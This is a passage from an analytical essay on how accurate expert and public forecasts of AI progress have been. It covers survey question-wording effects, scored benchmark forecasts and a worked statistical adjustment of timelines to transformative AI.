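The later surveys also still included tasks that AI had arguably done already. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, although Codex had been doing so since 2021. Either respondents didn't know what Codex could do or they had a stricter test in mind. The method made this worse, because Grace and colleagues fitted curves that start at zero probability on the day of the survey and so can't represent a task that is already feasible.

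A reader's comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* took such answers as a sign that the 2016 respondents had done well only by luck. The comment has some merit. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that, after six or seven years of fast progress, researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of them. For writing and coding, this was a change in the wrong direction.

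### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of test scores leave less room for dispute. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that runs prediction contests. Forecasters predicted how well the best AI would do on several tests in each of the next four years. The tests included MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge), which the 2022 tournament also used.

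The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% at the end of that month. They had expected about 52% in June 2025, so that forecast was roughly three years too late. For MMLU, they expected 57.1% by June 2022, and the score was 67.5%. Steinhardt, the one AI expert involved, had been surprised in 2021 that the forecasters expected such fast progress in mathematics. Progress was slower than forecast, however, on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberate tampering.

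Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
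| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 55% | 88% | 81% | Too early |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too late |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | Too late |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too late |
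| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | Too early |

The forecasts looked only one year ahead, which made them easier. While the survey was open, OpenAI also announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so respondents who answered after the announcement had much less progress left to predict.

These respondents weren't typical experts either. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and social media, and most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. Although half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, the group's median forecast was too early on only one of the five tests and too late on two. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the test results slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could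 easily be chance.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models met the higher level in all three. If the three outcomes were independent and these probabilities were right, all three would happen about 12% of the time, so the result is at most a weak sign that respondents expected these changes too late. Epoch AI thinks respondents underrated how much models could help people without expert training make such weapons.

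### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) new questions every month. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes it as a way to track what experts and the public believe about AI and why. At launch, the panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panellists give probabilities or ranges on questions with stated rules for judging the answer, and explain their reasoning. The institute plans to continue for three years and to repeat many questions. The eighth wave repeated one from the first, about AI's impact on society by 2040.

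LEAP's questions have fixed dates and stated rules, which avoids several faults of the older record, but most of them concern 2030 or 2040, so few can be scored yet.

In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts. Under the forecasting question's rules, the 2026 result can't now be lower than 33%, so the 2030 forecast was about five years too late.

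That is a striking miss, but the test was very small. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The 2026 forecast of 14% equals about two problems, so it was too low by about three, and luck could account for some of that.

23% of the experts expected AI to nearly master FrontierMath, a math benchmark, by the end of 2030. By Todd's figures, the best score was already 94% in September 2026. If that counts as near mastery, the other 77% predicted it at least four years too late.

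The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported another 23% figure from the same panel, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the question had asked what share of panellists would later choose that scenario as the best match for what happened. Someone could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute changed its wording, and it would be wrong to score the figure in 2030 as a probability of rapid progress.

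The leaders of AI companies have mostly named earlier dates than the panel. Few of their dates have passed, but Elon Musk's has. In December 2024 Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. When that date came, AI still did worse than ordinary people on many everyday tasks, so the date was too early, though "increasingly likely" is not a firm prediction.

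### A 60% forecast and the Riemann hypothesis

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025, on whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of them. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

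The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, about 14 years before the deadline. That gap doesn't measure the experts' error, because the institute chose the 2040 date and the experts only gave a probability that the event would happen by then. Someone who gives a probability of 60% thinks the event will probably happen, and expects to be right about six times in ten.

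A forecaster who gave the success an 81% chance now deserves somewhat more trust than one who gave it 30%, because the first probability is 2.7 times the second. Showing that 60% was too low in general would take many such questions. If experts gave 60% to each of ten unrelated events and all ten happened, that would be hard to explain as luck, because the chance of it would be only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, if the forecasts were right.

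How soon the proof came is better evidence. If the chance is the same every year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 is about 6% a year, or about 7% for the first 14 months. Many panellists would have given those months less, since they presumably expected AI to be better at mathematics in the 2030s than in 2026. So the proof probably came sooner than most of the panel expected. Even so, events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14, and this result isn't independent of the Putnam, theorem and FrontierMath results, because much the same improvement in mathematical reasoning produced them all.

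### Adoption and employment

Forecasts of AI's use and effects have a shorter record, with errors in both directions. The revenue forecast for 2025 looks like the worst in AI Digest's survey, because actual revenue was almost twice the $16 billion predicted. Measured in time, however, the forecast was only about five months too late. Epoch AI estimates that the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and it then grew 4.8-fold in a year. At a steady growth rate, it would have passed $16 billion in early August 2025. Part of the error arose because the survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure.

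Respondents expected public concern to grow about fivefold, and this forecast was too early. Some who gave the highest forecasts thought job losses would alarm people by the end of 2025.

The most famous employment forecast of the period was also too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at finding many kinds of abnormality, but in 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists and training programmes offered a record number of places. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Like Simon's and Minsky's forecasts, this is one scientist's remark and therefore weak evidence about experts in general.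 But it failed in the same way as the driverless-car forecasts, because the technology worked before it changed the industry.

Surveys of AI researchers can't show whether such forecasts are too early or too late, because their questions about occupations are also about when AI could feasibly do the work. In 2016 the researchers' median dates were 2027 for truck driving and 2031 for retail sales. By 2022 and 2023 researchers gave later dates for both jobs and for surgery, and an earlier date only for AI research.

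LEAP's forecasts of adoption and employment are specific enough to score, but not until 2030. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours that year, up from about 4% in late 2024, which requires about 27% growth a year. The forecast for driverless vehicles is 20% of US ride-hailing trips, up from 0.27%, so their share would have to double roughly every 12 months. The superforecasters' figure of 8% would require it to double about every 15 months.

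The panel expects AI to have a much smaller effect on jobs than some company leaders do. The median expert expects white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Todd's review found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on employment by late 2026. The lack of a large effect by then rules out only the earliest part of Amodei's timeframe.

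## What expert surveys say about advanced AI, and how the questions shape the answers

Readers most want to correct the forecast dates for AI that can do everything people can. Surveys of published AI researchers include two questions about this. The first is when high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is when full automation of labour will be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues report the years in which the pooled answers reach a 10% and a 50% chance.

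| Survey | Machine intelligence, 10% | Machine intelligence, 50% | Full automation, 10% | Full automation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey also invited authors from four more conferences and journals, but this doesn't explain the shift, because authors from the original two answered much as the others did. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the most recent median from a large survey was still 2047 in early 2026. Prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s.

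A median also doesn't show how wide the forecast is. By Adamczewski's calculation, the 2023 answers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

As with the narrower tasks, half of the respondents estimated the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of existing, and half estimated the chance that it would exist by a given date. In the questionnaire published by AI Impacts (2022), those dates were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers in both formats, since "a 50% chance within 20 years" can answer either question.

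The table gives the median answers in 2023, before any curve-fitting, from Adamczewski.

| Question | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (machine intelligence) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

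Respondents asked to name years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The organisers assigned the question formats at random, so the difference comes from the wording rather than from who answered.

After fitting curves and averaging them, Grace and colleagues got medians of 17 years with one question format and 34 with the other, or about 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two. Using only one format would move that date seven years earlier or ten years later, with no new evidence about AI.

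Wording can matter even more for small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe. Those who first saw example odds of other unlikely events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who didn't. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers.

### Asking about tasks or occupations

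The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger. In 2023 it was 69 years, from 2047 for tasks to 2116 for occupations, and it was more than 60 years in both earlier surveys. But occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence.

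Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain the gap only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Respondents may also have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or ignored the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

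Respondents also named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77. Researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks in mathematics have since proved decades too late, so some of the very late dates for full automation may rest on the same mistake.

A third method gives a date close to the one for tasks. Respondents estimated what share of the progress needed for human-level performance had occurred in their own area of AI since they began working in it. Extrapolating from that rate gave a median of 19 years until the area reached human level, compared with 24 years for high-level machine intelligence and 93 for full automation.

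Adamczewski thinks it is legitimate to treat the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question. Pooling the answers with equal weight, and using the median respondent's probability in each year instead of the mean, gives a 50% date of 2073. But pooling makes sense only if respondents understood both questions to mean the same thing. If many of them took the occupations question to be about adoption, the combined date mixes forecasts of capability and adoption.

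Articles that give a date from the survey mostly give only the earlier one, for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave the date for tasks, the date for occupations, or both. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

These gaps are larger than any correction the record of past forecasts could support. The long-range forecasts that Mullins analysed were about one year too late on average. The largest error among the scored AI tasks was 33 years, for publishable theorems, which is still less than half the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Moving 2047 by five years to correct for experts' bias changes the date much less than the choice of which question to quote.

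### The newest figures

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they perform, at up to five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

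The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive this century, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2047 date from the survey of AI authors. The panel's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. An overall 50% chance is 62.5% of that 80%, and their answers reach that point around 2057, though this estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers. The experts therefore expected AGI about ten years later than the AI authors had expected high-level machine intelligence, although the panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows much higher costs. The panel's mix of economists, policy specialists and AI researchers may partly explain the difference.

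The same experts also gave answers about software that are hard to reconcile. They forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours, a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert also gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, which implies a doubling every two and a half to three years after 2026. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may think differently when they choose a date than when they choose a length, just as the AI authors did with years and probabilities.

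Progress was ahead of the faster forecast before the survey closed. On 8 May METR's results included an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached three hours and six minutes.

### The scenario question

The institute initially reported that the panel's first wave gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. That figure was the share of panellists whom experts expected to choose the rapid scenario over a slow or moderate one, so the question had not measured how likely they thought rapid progress was.

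A share of votes can differ greatly from a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to call it rapid, and if it doesn't, 15% will call it rapid anyway. The expected share is then:

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.225

This expert would answer about 23% while believing the chance was 10%. Some panellists probably didn't do this calculation and gave their own probability, so nobody can recover the experts' beliefs from the average.

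The institute asked the question this way because there is no objective measure of "rapid" progress, but the panel's vote in 2030 will give researchers a number for scoring the forecasts. After the criticism, the institute corrected the wording of its report.

Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI handled about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and the survey offered no slower option. Reading that scenario may have made fast progress seem normal. The institute replied that anyone who expected slower progress could still choose the slow scenario as the closest match, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes.

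The 2026 question about AGI again depends on the panel's later opinion, but forecasters give the probability that a majority will agree, which is easier to interpret. The ninth wave's scenarios instead gave forecasters a particular speed of progress to consider when estimating risks, so they didn't also have to guess how others would classify that progress (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

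### Researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and the public

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates than the panel. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's current term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was five to ten years away, possibly nearer five.

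Staff at these companies may share some of this confidence. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. But in the panel's first three waves, people working in the AI industry gave much the same forecasts as computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 (about 8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce 5%. Only about a quarter of the industry members worked for one of five leading companies, so these comparisons could hide a difference between those companies and the rest of the industry.

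The public expects slower progress than experts or superforecasters. For the eight-hour software tasks, the public's median date was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts in the 2022 tournament, so their order has reversed, at least on this question.

Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders usually predicted advances a little too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. This is a reason to take the leaders' short-range forecasts more seriously than their reputation suggests, but it doesn't test their dates for AGI.

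How people come to take a survey can affect its results as much as their profession does. AI Digest's respondents chose to take part, and they were given the same definition of high-level machine intelligence as the AI authors. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reports that 90% expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and that many resembled junior members of the AI safety community.

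Differences among the AI authors were smaller. In 2023, neither years in the field nor number of citations significantly affected the dates they gave. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. People with such degrees replied at only 84% of the overall rate, so Grace thinks a fully representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier date.

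### Do forecasters keep revising in one direction?

Nobody can yet compare these long-range dates with the event, but the way forecasters revise them gives an indirect test. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040 but expects to say 50% next year. They already have reason to think 40% is too low, so they should say 50% now. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the expected revision is zero:

probability today = average of next year's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is

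If forecasters repeatedly raise their probability that a technology will arrive by a given date, they have probably been too slow to expect progress, and the opposite is probably true if they repeatedly lower it.

The rule applies to the probability of the event by a fixed date, not to the median date. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, its median date is always about 13 and a half years away, so every year that passes without the event moves the median a year later, even though the forecaster hasn't made a mistake. The median dates in surveys should therefore tend to drift a little later as long as the event hasn't happened.

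To apply the test to the AI authors, we need their probabilities for one fixed year. A smooth curve through the 10% and 50% dates in each survey gives roughly these chances:

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence by 2047 | Full automation of labour by 2116 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 36% | 43% |
| 2022 | 35% | 35% |
| 2023 | 50% | 50% |

The estimated chance of high-level machine intelligence barely changed and then rose sharply, while the chance of full automation fell and then rose, so neither column shows a steady trend. With only two revisions in each column, even two rises would have been weak evidence of one.

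Different people answered each survey, so some of the changes may reflect who replied. For the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. That group's pooled median for high-level machine intelligence had moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, far more than three uneventful years would be expected to add. Newly contacted researchers gave 2060, about the same as the 2016 survey. So researchers whose forecasts about mathematics later proved too late had, if anything, been moving their long-range dates in the wrong direction.

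Since 2023 most revisions have been towards faster progress. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. An expected score should follow the same rule as a probability, so these rises fit the view that forecasters had underrated AI. But the rises were small, and 11% of individuals lowered their forecast by more than a point, compared with 15% who raised it by that much.

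Even a well-calibrated forecaster can make several revisions in the same direction if there are a few large surprises. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 36% chance by 2047 and thinks there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough in the coming year. A breakthrough would raise the forecast to 63%, and a year without one would lower it to 33%. The probability-weighted average of the two is still 36%, but the forecast falls slightly in most years. If breakthroughs really have a 10% chance each year, two or more will come within seven years about 15% of the time, and the forecaster will look as though their earlier forecasts were too late.

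One surprise can also move many forecasts at once. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their dates for automated AI researchers to 2027 after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI itself was probably causing most of the speed-up. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance that such researchers would arrive before 2029. Because the forecasters were all responding to the same report, their revisions count as roughly one piece of evidence. The same is true of the revisions between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier.

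The objection weakens with each new surprise. If breakthroughs have a 10% chance each year, the chance of three or more in seven years is less than 3%. After that many, it would be more natural to conclude that the forecaster had underestimated how often breakthroughs come, which is a way of predicting too late.

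## How far to adjust an expert date for transformative AI

The AI authors' median date for high-level machine intelligence, 2047, is now about 20 years away. Many people use it as a rough date for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Those who would first move it earlier argue roughly as follows:

1. Experts have predicted AI's capabilities too late.
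2. They use the same judgement to predict transformative AI.
3. So transformative AI will probably come sooner than they predict.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a version of this argument. It warns that even leading researchers keep underestimating progress in their own field, so companies and governments that rely on their forecasts will prepare too slowly.

The argument for moving the date later starts from deployment:

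1. Experts have predicted the deployment of new technologies too early.
2. AI can transform society only once people deploy it widely.
3. So transformative AI will probably come later than they predict.

### Do errors about tests carry over to the economy?

Experts' worst errors about AI's capabilities have been in mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Prize problems, in November 2026, about 28 years before that date. But the 2016 survey's forecasts for tasks expected within ten years have not tended to be too early or too late, and in 2023 Asterisk judged that survey's forecasts "just right". The first premise is therefore true of mathematics and many test scores, but doubtful for capabilities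 in general.

Some forecasters have also already corrected their own mistakes. Todd blames two mistakes for forecasts from early 2025 that were too slow: expecting a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and overlooking that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had fixed both by the end of 2025, so moving Todd's newer dates earlier because of the old misses would correct the same mistakes twice.

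The second premise matters more, because nobody can yet check a predicted date for transformative AI against the outcome. The best test of that premise so far is a forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with prizes for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance. Across all the questions, their forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. Because the errors went in different directions in different categories, forecasters were not simply underestimating everything to do with AI.

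Prieto points out some weaknesses in this evidence. Part of the computing category was about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months depends on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 had much effect on the economy.

More recently, however, forecasters have been too late about AI sales and use as well as test scores. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. They were still right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment, and $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's economic output.

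People who expect a long wait don't necessarily expect slow progress on tests. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI and expects the full automation of remote work to take decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think test scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. For someone with Erdil's view, a surprisingly high score is a weak reason to change the forecast date.

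In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil argues that AI would be able to do all remote work in about a decade if the trends in its economic impact continued, but that those trends will probably slow down. Much earlier dates usually depend on AI speeding up its own development. Erdil doubts that this could suddenly make AI's real-world impact grow ten times faster, because researchers would still run short of real-world data and of computing power for experiments. Newer evidence on this point counts against Erdil. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI progress is now about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, though this is still far from ten times and is a speed-up in research rather than in economic impact.

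A more direct test will come in 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, that would not prove much about the experts' forecast, but it would be very hard to reconcile with the superforecasters'.

### Should deployment delays move the date later?

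The argument for later dates has a weaker first premise. The deployment forecasts that were most clearly too early, such as those for driverless taxis, came mostly from people with something to sell. Panels of forecasters have recently been too late about AI's revenue and its use at work.

The argument also has a problem when applied to survey dates. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore adoption, so the 2047 date doesn't include it. Someone who wants to know when AI will transform the economy has to add the time that deployment takes, even if the experts have no bias. Adding that time converts a date for AI's capability into a date for its economic effect, which is different from correcting an error in the forecast.

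The second premise may be false as well, depending on what counts as a transformation. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, suggests several possible thresholds: AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the speed of technological progress. Only the threshold about jobs clearly requires most businesses to adopt AI. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* thought these events could come years apart. Deployment delays are a good reason to move a date for mass unemployment later, but a poor reason to do the same for AI that could take control.

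### Why twenty misses can count as one or two

Suppose that errors about capability do carry over. A long list of missed forecasts may still be only a little evidence, because one unexpected advance can make many forecasts wrong at once. Let n forecasts have errors with the same variance v (a measure of spread), and let every pair of errors have the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the average error is then:

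v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of m independent errors has a variance of v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent forecasts that would be equally informative:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasts (20 ÷ 14.3). Collecting more of the same kind hardly helps, since even a million would be equivalent to no more than about 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7). With a correlation of 0.3, the 20 forecasts would be equivalent to about three independent ones.

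*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that when sources tend to err together, the value of each further source can fall very quickly. A rule of thumb from INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, is that ten similar experts may provide as much information as two or three independent ones. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

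*Expert Aggregation with Dependence* (Kallen and Cooke, 2002) measured how often experts err in the same direction. In one panel for nuclear safety regulators, eight experts answered 23 questions with known answers. On ten of the questions, all eight best guesses fell on the same side of the truth. If the experts had erred independently, this would probably have happened on one question at most. The average correlation between them was 0.55, which makes the eight equivalent to about 1.7 independent experts. In a panel of five property investment managers, the correlation was 0.32, which makes the five equivalent to about 2.2. But across 26 panels, Kallen and Cooke could rule out independence in only about half. The other panels mostly had few questions, so there may have been too little data to detect dependence.

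Those figures describe different experts answering the same question. For the AI record, the relevant correlation is between errors on different questions, and 0.7 is only an illustrative value for it. That value is plausible for the mathematics forecasts, whose errors had largely the same cause. Errors from different years are probably less correlated. Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated progress in the first contest and again in a follow-up for 2023, which is better evidence of bias than two misses in the same month would be.

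### A worked adjustment

A log-normal distribution is a convenient way to describe an uncertain wait, because it has a long right tail and never gives a negative number of years. The logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. Suppose the median wait is 20 years and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 1. The chance that the event comes within five years is:

Φ((ln 5 − ln 20) ÷ 1) = Φ(−1.39) ≈ 8%

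Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre. The table shows the effect of halving the median, raising it by half, or keeping it the same and widening the distribution.

| Adjustment | Median wait | Log standard deviation | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 1 | 8% | 14% |
| Halve the median | 10 years | 1 | 24% | 4% |
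| Raise the median by half | 30 years | 1 | 4% | 24% |
| Widen only | 20 years | 1.5 | 18% | 23% |

Widening more than doubles the chance of transformative AI within five years, although it involves no claim that experts are too late. It has a larger effect on that chance than moving the median five years earlier, which would raise it to only 14%. A reader who worries about the next five years should therefore care about scatter as much as lean. (Widening also makes a very long wait more likely, whereas moving the median earlier makes it less likely.)

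Real surveys differ in width by even more than this. The pooled answers in the 2023 survey of AI authors imply a log standard deviation of about 1.5. The median expert's dates for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey imply about 0.8, partly because those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The two surveys' medians are only three years apart, but the difference in width has a large effect on the chance of early arrival. With a 20-year median, a log standard deviation of 0.8 gives a 4% chance within five years, while 1.5 gives 18%.

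How far should the median itself move? Suppose that in 20 scored forecasts AI typically took half as long as experts expected, and that the individual errors had a log standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that before looking at these forecasts, a reader thought experts had no lean, give or take 0.5 on the same scale, or a factor of about 1.65 in either direction. The standard way of combining the reader's starting view with the record gives the record a weight of:

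0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1² ÷ m)

If the 20 errors are independent, m is 20 and the weight is 83%, so the median should fall from 20 years to about 11. If their correlation is 0.7, m is 1.4 and the weight is 26%, so the median should fall only to about 17 years. The chance of transformative AI within five years then rises from 8% to 11%. Even this smaller adjustment assumes that errors about tests carry over completely to transformative AI. If only half of the lean carries over, the median should be about 18 years.

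Someone who suspected more strongly from the start that experts predict too late would move the date further. But someone who accepts the correlation would halve the median after 20 misses only if they already believed much of that adjustment was warranted.

### Widening the range

Ord thinks most people should stop arguing about whether transformative AI is near or far, and use a broad range instead. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure of a narrow range, and many of them have broad ranges themselves. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI very soon, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then, and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

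The record of past forecasts supports widening the range around an expert's date more than it supports moving the date earlier or later. Energy experts' ranges were too narrow, and some of the RAND experts' dates were decades too early while others were decades too late. Forecasters still underestimate the chance of surprises in AI. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times in November.

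Some evidence weighs against widening the range of dates. Prieto found very weak signs that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI were underconfident on yes-or-no questions, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50%. The AI authors' pooled distribution is also already very wide, because it includes disagreement between respondents as well as each respondent's own uncertainty. A reader who starts from that distribution has less reason to widen it than one who starts from a single expert's range or the panel's median answers.

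### Weighting by track record

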